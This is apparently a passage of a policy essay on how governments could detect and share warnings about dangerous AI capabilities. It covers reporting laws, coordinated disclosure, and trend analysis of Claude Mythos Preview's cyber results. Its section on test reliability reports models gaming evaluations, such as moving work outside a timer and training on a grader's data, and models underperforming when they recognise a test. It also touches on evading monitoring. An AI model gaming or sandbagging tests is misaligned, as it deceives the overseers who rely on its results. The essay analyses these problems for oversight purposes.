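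The scientists proposed early-warning thresholds so that governments would not have to agree first on what counts as "serious". A threshold only marks the point at which people look more closely, so governments can set it as a score on a named test. Crossing a threshold does not prove that a model is dangerous, which should also make it easier for a government to admit. The risk framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already works on two levels, with early-warning indicators below red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, deception and other dangers. According to Concordia AI, an accompanying technical report checks 18 leading models against them. So the method is at least workable, although getting rival governments to accept a common set of indicators would be much harder than having one laboratory apply its own.

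This reply works well for cyberattacks, weapons and self-replication, where testers can count successes, but less well for power seeking and deception, because a model may behave differently outside the test. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the expert assessment on an "evaluation gap", which means that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict a model's risk in the real world. If every new model exceeds a threshold, the governments will need a higher one.

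Governments' own interests would also influence where they wanted thresholds set. A state whose models excel at breaking into networks might argue for a high threshold for cyber capabilities and a low one for capabilities in which its rival is stronger. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, supports checks that reveal neither a model's parameters nor trade secrets, but concedes that verification cannot remove politics from decisions about where to set red lines or whose test data to accept.

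### Shanghai, London and the letter of October 2026

The Shanghai scientists also asked for "global verifiable red lines" on what AI systems must never do, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI describes these as behavioural red lines. Shifting the red lines from ability to behaviour makes disputes easier to settle, because actions leave records, but it also delays warnings, since nobody can report a behaviour until a system has shown it in a test or in the world.

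In London the scientists focused on misuse by people. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) published the text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The signatories expected criminals, terrorists and others outside government, even those with minimal capacity, to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to jointly set cyber thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They considered delay especially important for open-weight models. They wanted a legal compact to back the thresholds because they no longer thought voluntary commitments were enough on their own. They also wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access, so that the defenders could repair systems before the wider release.

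In State A, these proposals would give the government legal grounds to postpone the release while hospitals and banks patched their software. Whether hospitals in State B could do the same would depend on who counted as a trusted defender. The scientists called arrangements across borders "essential" and gave the United States and China particular responsibility for coordination, which is more specific than anything in the Venice text. But they wanted governments to share "threat indicators", which are signs that somebody is using AI in an attack. They did not connect this sharing of information between states to the threshold with legal force that they also proposed.

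The scientists recommended that each leading jurisdiction build its own capacity to test models for cyberattack capabilities. This would also help with warnings, because State B and State C could judge a result from State A for themselves if they had access to the model or enough detail about the test.

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter outside the IDAIS series. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they asked for an international body to oversee containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of significant security incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 award with them, did not sign and has attributed recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. If he is right, the containment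 standards would do more good than the registry.

### The Global Call and existing laws

A wider campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, began on 22 September 2025 and urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines". Its organisers named many more dangers than the Beijing scientists had, including engineered pandemics, threats to national security, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and systematic violations of human rights.

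A long list attracts supporters, but many items on this one could not trigger a warning about a model. No test can show that a model will cause mass unemployment, because that depends on what employers do with it. The same problem arises with proposals from the 2025 Athens Roundtable. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) includes autonomous control of critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons among the areas for red lines, but cautions that the specific proposals did not have full consensus. A state decides whether to let an AI system run its power grid, so testers would not discover this by examining the model.

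Existing laws match the Global Call better on uses of AI than on capabilities. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined rules in the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Prohibitions there address uses, such as manipulating people, nearly four times as often as capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself. The researchers point out that prohibitions on uses can't be enforced until harm occurs. Only 22 per cent of all the provisions they mapped, including those on testing and reporting, are in binding law.

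The sample leaves out the United States and China, the two countries most likely to have a finding to report. It consists of states that, like State B, would mostly receive warnings, and few of them are ready to use one. Schwab and colleagues found that almost no public body set up to evaluate AI has the power to act on what it finds. Even if State A sent a precise and timely warning, the experts in State B who understood it would have to persuade another part of their government to act. The researchers argue that states can close such gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit.

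## Domestic reporting laws: what governments learn from developers

State A can warn State B only about what State A's officials know. In the example, they know about the model because the developer chose to tell them. If the developer had not, they might have learned of the danger only if a law required a report, and most current laws require reports when an incident occurs.

### What developers must report

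The earliest notice comes under Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act. A company must notify the European Commission when its general-purpose model meets the criterion for systemic risk, normally the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The company has two weeks from the day the model meets the criterion or the day the company knows that it will. Developers plan their use of computing power well ahead, so the notice can reach the Commission before training ends. The Commission then knows that a very large model is coming, but not what the model can do.

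Under Article 55, companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruptions of critical infrastructure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply, adds fixed deadlines for the first report. A company has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's parameters, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Companies that sign the code also send the AI Office a report on each model, including the results of their risk assessments, by the time they release it. In some cases they can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business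 days later.

In the United States the main reporting laws belong to individual states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
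- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

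Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

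New York and Illinois followed California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the core requirements as substantially the same in all three states, but New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, at 72 hours. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have covered a model that acted without a user's request in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

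Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but checks whether the company has followed the rules, not what its models can do. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

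China's rules mainly concern public services and network security. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm within ten working days of launch. The assessment mostly covers the content the service might produce. Under measures in force since November 2025, companies that run networks must report the more serious cyber security incidents to the provincial cyberspace authority within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. These deadlines are far shorter than California's but, like California's, they start only after an incident has occurred.

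| Law | What the company reports | Who receives it | Deadline | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A model meets, or will meet, the criterion for systemic risk | European Commission | Two weeks | Computing power |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents and possible remedies | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Incident |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days for the first report | Incident |
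| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Risk assessment of a model | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Release |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Incident |
| California, SB 53 | Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority | 24 hours | Incident |
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | An assessment by the company |
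| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Incident |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Incident |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority | 24 hours | Incident |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Emergency management agency | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | An assessment by the company |
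| China, generative AI rules | Security assessment and algorithm registration | Cyberspace authorities | Ten working days from launch for registration | Public service |
| China, incident measures | More serious cyber security incidents | Provincial cyberspace authority; for critical infrastructure, its regulator and the police | Four hours; one hour for critical infrastructure | Incident |

### A dangerous capability in an unreleased model

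Suppose State A's developer is a large Californian company that also sells its models in Europe. Its model has broken into a simulated network, but the company will not release it for six weeks. SB 53 does not treat this as a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. Theft of the model would not necessarily count either, unless it led to death or injury. If the company had signed the European code, it would have to report the same theft within five days.

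The quarterly summaries are more promising because they can cover a model before release. But if the company discovered something the day after sending one summary, it might not report it until the next, three months later, when the model would already have been on sale for about seven weeks. The summaries also cover only risks from internal use. A model that can break into other people's networks may pose little risk while only the company's staff use it, but far more once customers have it.

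California also requires developers to publish a report that summarizes any catastrophic risks they assessed when they release a model. Foreign governments can read the report, but so can attackers. The law allows developers to publish it on the day of release, which would leave a hospital in State B no time to prepare.

The European model report would probably give officials the most detail about the finding, because it covers what the company learned about the model's risks. It might arrive before release, but the code does not guarantee any time to act on it. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own research may not have to send a report, since the Act mainly covers models on the European market. A panel of independent experts can also alert the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, although the experts must first learn that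 the model exists.

The United States briefly had a federal rule that might have worked better. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results, even if they had not released the model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The states kept part of it, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois computing threshold mirrors the one in the order. The June 2026 framework for early government access is voluntary.

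Even the old order had a serious gap, which Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) identified in *AI Emergency Preparedness* while the order was in force. Developers had to report test results but did not have to run any tests. If researchers noticed a worrying ability during ordinary work rather than in a formal safety test, the company did not have to report it.

A worried employee may therefore be the most likely source of an early report in California. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It forbids developers to punish them for telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger has not yet caused harm. But the employee would have to believe that the model could contribute to harm on the scale the law describes, and be willing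 to report their employer.

### What officials may pass abroad

Once a report reaches a government, confidentiality rules affect whether another state hears about it. Article 78 of the EU AI Act is the clearest example. It protects trade secrets and other confidential information, but allows the Commission and EU member states to share it with regulators in other countries where this is necessary and an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. It also preserves officials' ability to issue warnings, including across borders. The EU could therefore negotiate such an agreement with State B and share a model's test results under it, though the Act does not require this.

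California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cyber security and national security. The law doesn't list foreign governments as recipients. It doesn't forbid the federal government to pass on what it receives, but a federal statute, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority. Officials might be able to warn another state that a model can break into networks without violating that statute, but they would be more likely to violate it if they included the company's methods for eliciting the capability.

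The summaries of internal-use risks are harder to share than the incident reports, although they are more likely to contain an early finding. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to let only staff with a specific need to know see them. Its clause on sending reports to the federal government mentions reports from employees, which could include a whistleblower's account of a dangerous model, but not the company's own summaries. Illinois similarly restricts access to the summaries, and its sharing clause covers only incident reports. Both states also exempt incident reports and summaries from public records requests, so a foreign government could not get them that way.

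Chinese rules in force since September 2021 bar companies and individuals from giving information about an undisclosed software flaw to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. If a Chinese developer's model found a flaw in an American browser, the developer could tell the browser's maker but apparently not the American cyber security agency. The rules apply to companies and individuals, so the Chinese government could still warn the American government itself.

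A company can sometimes bypass these restrictions by telling a foreign government directly, as OpenAI belatedly did with Australia in 2026. But the company then decides which countries to warn and when.

### From the tester to the people who can act

In 2024 policy researchers set out a process called coordinated disclosure for handling capability reports in the United States. They adapted it from cyber security, where someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before making the flaw public. Reports would concern dual-use capabilities, meaning those that could help both attackers and defenders.

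The first to find the capability may be the developer's own testers, an outside evaluator, a government institute or an independent researcher. The finder reports it to a coordinator, preferably a government office with secure systems and staff who understand AI evaluations. An outside researcher would normally tell the developer too. The coordinator's job is to make reporting easy and safe, with a standard form and legal protection for people who might otherwise fear a lawsuit or a leak.

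The coordinator then sorts the report by type and urgency and decides who needs to see it. A finding about cyberattacks would go to a working group led by the national cyber security agency, while one about biological weapons might go to health and defence officials. The working groups could include companies that can help, such as cloud providers or firms that make DNA to order. The lead agency checks the finding, and the group decides what to do. If the danger is severe and urgent, the matter goes to the president's national security staff.

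In State A, the working group could use the developer's model to look for flaws in the software that hospitals and power companies run, and have its makers fix them before the model is released. It would also ask the developer to protect the model against theft. Warning other governments is one of the later options. American officials might warn their Five Eyes partners or work through the Australia Group, in which states coordinate export controls to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons.

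The process gives defenders time only while potential attackers do not know about the capability or cannot use a model that has it. Telling State B is therefore easier to justify than telling State C. Warning State C would give up secrecy, and defenders everywhere would then have to finish their repairs before State C could steal the model or build its own. That risk may be acceptable if State C is a year behind, but much less so if it is a month behind.

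Experts who advised on the process also warned against waiting for a sudden jump. A model might become dangerous through many small gains, none surprising enough to prompt a report. A coordinator that received results regularly could add up these gains and warn another government that a threshold was getting close.

Coordinated disclosure still depends on somebody making a report. Wasil and colleagues suggest several ways for a government to find out more actively:

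- **Interviews.** Officials would speak regularly, perhaps every month, with researchers at the three to five leading developers, and ask which abilities impressed or worried them and how much AI was speeding up their own work.
- **Hotlines.** Employees could call staff trained to recognise an AI emergency, with legal protection for those who came forward.
- **Embedded auditors.** Government inspectors would work inside the companies, attend meetings and see security-relevant information, much as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.
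- **Government tests.** Public institutes would examine the models themselves, though when Wasil and colleagues wrote, companies gave them access voluntarily.
- **Open sources and intelligence.** Analysts would follow public discussion of AI breakthroughs and look for unusually rapid purchases of AI hardware.

Interviews seem especially useful for detecting capability jumps, because a researcher can mention something surprising that no test was designed to measure. They are also cheap, but the company may choose whom officials meet or advise staff to say little. Embedded auditors would notice this more easily. State B could not place auditors in State A's companies without permission, but it could follow open sources and might learn of a jump before any notification arrived.

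Detecting a dangerous capability may not help if the information stops with a junior official. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a staff member who hears about a model that greatly accelerates AI research but does not know whom to tell, or tells a senior official who does not see why it is a security matter. Their recommendations include a dedicated preparedness office, plans with triggers agreed in advance, regular drills, and a way for governments to tell each other quickly about AI emergencies.

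American intelligence agencies solved a similar problem in 1959 with CRITIC, a system that gives urgent warnings priority over other messages. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that in its first year CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A government could probably build a similar system for AI more easily than it could get companies to supply the information it would carry.

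### Does a duty to report discourage testing?

A company that doesn't test for dangerous capabilities will have none to report, so a reporting law may reward the company that tests least. Executive Order 14110 had this weakness. The summaries California requires have it too, since a company has to summarise only the assessments it has made.

The company could run fewer attempts or use weaker elicitation without stopping its tests altogether. State A's model succeeded in two of fifty attempts, or 4 per cent. If that is its true success rate and each attempt is independent, a developer that ran only ten attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no success and so missing the danger, compared with about 13 per cent for one that ran fifty. Both developers could truthfully report that they had tested the model.

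A law can reduce this incentive by requiring the tests as well as the report, as the EU AI Act already does. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to comply up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

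SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities. But according to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", so a company can comply while committing to very little testing. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework.

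Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that teams in a government-run AI project report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. The first two kinds of report do not depend on finding anything, so a team could not avoid them by not testing for the listed capabilities. Earlier versions of developers' own frameworks called for new tests after each twofold increase in effective compute at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew ninefold in a year, the twofold rule would require tests about three times that year and the sixfold rule about once.

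The sensible version of this duty for State A would require developers to report even when their tests found nothing, and to state how many attempts they made and which tools they gave the model. Officials could then tell whether a reassuring result came from careful testing. They would still be relying on the developer's effort, so for the most dangerous capabilities a government tester should be able to repeat the evaluation before release.

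## Claude Mythos Preview: how to tell whether a capability gain was unexpected

A government that has full test results still has to decide whether they are unexpected. This was hard with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix flaws in important software. People who studied the model closely put its cyber abilities from three weeks to seven months ahead of the trend.

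### What the British testers found

AISI, the British testing institute, had access to the model before deployment. The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

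AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that the newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A state that had told others about the first result would soon have needed to send an update, even though the model's name had not changed.

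The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also compared Mythos Preview with the trend in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each of a set of narrower tasks would take an expert, then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI said that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" both trends, but it could not tell whether this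 was an isolated break or the start of faster progress.

It also could not measure the size of the gap well, because Mythos Preview completed all of its longest tasks every time. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours.

### Three weeks ahead, or seven months?

The essay *How good is Mythos?*, also from May 2026, pooled the trends on several public cyber tests and found Mythos Preview only about three weeks ahead of trend. In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and found a lead of seven months (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026).

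The essay came out before AISI published its results for the newer version, which explains part of the difference. Another part comes from how the essay reads the results of CyberGym, a test in which a model has to crash a program by using a known flaw. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8, both close to the trend, and the essay treats this as the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspects that models were already close to the highest achievable score on CyberGym, so even a much better model could not have scored much higher. Newer tests that left more room for higher scores did show a gap.

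Epoch AI's estimate therefore seems the better one when the task is writing attacks that exploit known flaws. It is much less certain that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a software library that other AI tools had already searched.

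People have used the same scores to argue both that Claude Mythos Preview's general ability was close to trend and that it was a jump. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, wrote that the model was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, relied on a graph by the writer Ramez Naam. Epoch AI had not published an official score for the model. A commenter on Benjamin Todd's newsletter pointed out that Naam had converted scores from Anthropic's own version of the index, the same scores that others cited as evidence of a jump.

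Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead when compared with Anthropic's earlier models, but only one or two months ahead when compared with every developer's models. The difference would make sense if part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals, although the two indexes also use different tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis that takes the jump more seriously, doubts Naam's conversion but accepts that Anthropic's internal tests may exaggerate the gain.

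| Comparison | Mythos Preview's lead over the trend |
|---|---|
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Well above two earlier trends, by an amount the tasks could not measure |
| *How good is Mythos?*, public cyber tests | 0.75 months; 2.6 months at the 90th percentile |
| Epoch AI, index of cyber tests | 7 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 |
| *How good is Mythos?*, Anthropic's index and Anthropic's models | 5 to 7 months |
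| *How good is Mythos?*, Epoch's index and all developers' models | 1 to 2 months |

Whether a model appears ahead of the trend also depends on how it is dated. *How good is Mythos?* notes that the trend lines date other models from their general release, but Mythos Preview from its announcement. If the same ability had reached the public three months later, a lead of one or two months would have become a lag behind the trend.

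### Four baselines

All the comparisons in the table use trend extrapolation as their baseline. Someone plots the results of earlier models against time, fits a line and extends it to the new model's date. This needs only public data, but the line depends on the start date chosen. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this training have gained only 6 points a year. Progress also sped up at different times on different measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration on the index to April 2024, and a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024.

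Anthropic ran its own version of this test on Mythos Preview. It split the history of its index at a chosen model, fitted one straight line before the split and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three splits and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, growth went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the split that gave the lowest ratio, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the split that gave the highest. Moving the split barely changed the earlier slope but more than doubled the later one, because the later slope depended on very few models.

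A second baseline is the developer's own prediction before training. The developer knows how much computing power it will use and which methods it has changed, so it should be hard to surprise. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had predicted how well GPT-4 would model text by using small versions trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Such a prediction may not cover the ability to break into networks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. A company could therefore predict its model's general ability correctly and still fail to foresee the danger. Other governments would also need to see the prediction before the results came in. Scientists at the first IDAIS meeting wanted developers to give roughly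 this kind of advance prediction to their own authorities.

Governments could instead use expert forecasts, which do not depend on the company. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records. In 2026 it reported that recent results on AI tests suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If forecasters usually underestimate progress, nearly every leading model will exceed their forecasts, and a warning based on those forecasts will mean little.

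A forecast can still identify a real surprise on a narrow question. Researchers measured the length of the tasks that models could complete without writing out their reasoning, known as the no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) time horizon. This ability matters because developers read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers predicted that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026 they tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, or 8 minutes to an hour with the full uncertainty included. Even the low end of the wider range is above the 7-minute figure for 2028.

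The simplest baseline is the previous model. AISI's averages of 22 and 16 steps are a comparison of this kind, which requires no forecast. But every new leading model beats the last one at something, so a rule would need to set how large a gain counts. The gain also depends on how often a company releases models. If ability doubles every four months, a company that releases monthly will improve by about 19 per cent each time, and one that releases yearly will improve eightfold. Only the yearly releases would look like jumps, though both companies are progressing at the same speed.

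### How far ahead of trend was Claude Opus 4.6?

Time horizons make it possible to put a number on a surprise. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the trend predicts

H(t) = H0 × 2^((t − t0)/D)

where H0 is the horizon of a reference model released at time t0, and D is the doubling time. A new model's lead is the extra time the trend would have needed to reach the same result:

lead = D × log2(observed horizon ÷ predicted horizon)

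METR's figures for two earlier Anthropic models show how much depends on D. METR measured each model's horizon, the length of software task at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon was 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 73 days later. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Predicted horizon | Lead of Opus 4.6 |
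|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 565 minutes | About 31 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 471 minutes | About 80 days |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 414 minutes | About 156 days |

The gain from 320 to 719 minutes is about 1.17 doublings. That should take 104 days on the fastest trend and 229 days on the slowest, but it took 73. Opus 4.6 was therefore one month or five months ahead of the trend, depending on how far back the trend starts.

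The newer model may not have been ahead of the fastest trend at all. Its horizon of 719 minutes falls just inside METR's interval for Opus 4.5, which ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Between the two estimates, in March 2026, METR also made a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. If the full correction applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon would fall to 256 minutes, and the newer model's lead on the fastest trend would roughly double to 60 days.

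The same method is even less informative about Mythos Preview. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version, and considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview appeared about two months after Opus 4.6, when the three trends predict horizons of roughly 19, 16½ and 15 hours. The model could therefore have been far ahead of all three trends or behind the fastest one. Marcus adds that success half the time is a low bar, and that METR's horizons at 80 per cent success are much shorter. This objection matters less for a warning about cyberattacks, since an attacker can often try again.

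### How tests can miss a surprise or create one

Elicitation can change a result more than a new model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, used its standard software. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the higher figure. If a government had set its baseline with the standard software and then accepted OpenAI's result, 37 points of the apparent gain would have come from the change of software.

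AISI avoids this problem in its trend by giving every model the same simple tools and the same limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, but without the limit the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for the 32-step attack, and results were still improving at that limit. A government needs fixed test conditions to detect a jump, but it needs to remove the limits to find out how dangerous a model is. State A would need to run both tests and tell State B which result it was reporting.

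Ordinary testing mistakes can also make a capability gain look larger than it was. Anthropic found that its tests had been giving some models only a fifth of the working memory they could use, and reran them for Claude Opus 4.6. Otherwise, the old model's scores would have stayed too low, and the new model would have seemed to improve more than it did.

Cheating can also inflate a score. In a test of how much it could speed up a training program, Mythos Preview moved the work to a part of the program that the timer didn't cover. In a forecasting test, it found the data the grader would use and trained on them. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before, and left the affected runs out of the final scores. A tester who finds such a run can count it as a success, count it as a failure or discard it, and each choice gives a different result. Because of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6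 Sol, METR published three time horizons for the model in June 2026, and did not consider the figures robust. For a state deciding whether to send a warning, the cheating may matter more than the score.

A model may also have seen the answers during training. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent, ten months ahead of the trend. But an OpenAI audit had found that at least 16 per cent of the problems were faulty, many because they rejected correct solutions. *How good is Mythos?* calculates that the model must have passed more than half of the faulty problems, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that memorisation is not the main explanation for the gain.

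Models that recognise tests create the opposite error. If a model performs worse when it detects signs of a test, its results stay on trend while its real ability rises. When testers later find a way to bring out that ability, they record a jump that happened months earlier. The warning to other governments would then give a precise but wrong date.

### Are sudden gains real?

Researchers have long debated whether abilities appear suddenly at all. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On the tasks they collected, performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted the rise.

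Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts only if all are right. A model that gets each part right 50 per cent of the time gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 80 per cent per part it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, 60 per cent of the time. The underlying skill improves steadily, but a test that gives no partial credit shows almost no progress and then a sudden jump. When the three researchers used scores that gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

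Later work suggests that the scoring doesn't fully explain sudden gains. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which models performed at chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with smoother scores. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task to estimate when larger models would acquire the ability without it. In some cases, this worked with models trained with a quarter of the larger models' computing power. So an ability that appears suddenly may still be partly predictable if someone thought to look for it.

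AISI's best-known result has the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues described, because a model "finishes" the 32-step attack only if it completes every step. If the steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from 90 to 96 per cent would raise the chance of finishing from about 3 to 27 per cent. The real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, but the rise in the average number of steps completed, from 16 to 22, is more gradual than the rise in finishes, from none to 3. *How good is Mythos?* adds that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt.

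This is a good argument against calling the result a break in the trend, but not against reporting it. A hospital loses control of its network when an attacker completes the last step, even if the attacker's average score had been rising smoothly. The all-or-nothing score is therefore often a better guide to the harm for a state deciding whether to warn others, while the smoother score is more useful for predicting when a model will be able to complete the last step.

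### The chance of missing a dangerous model

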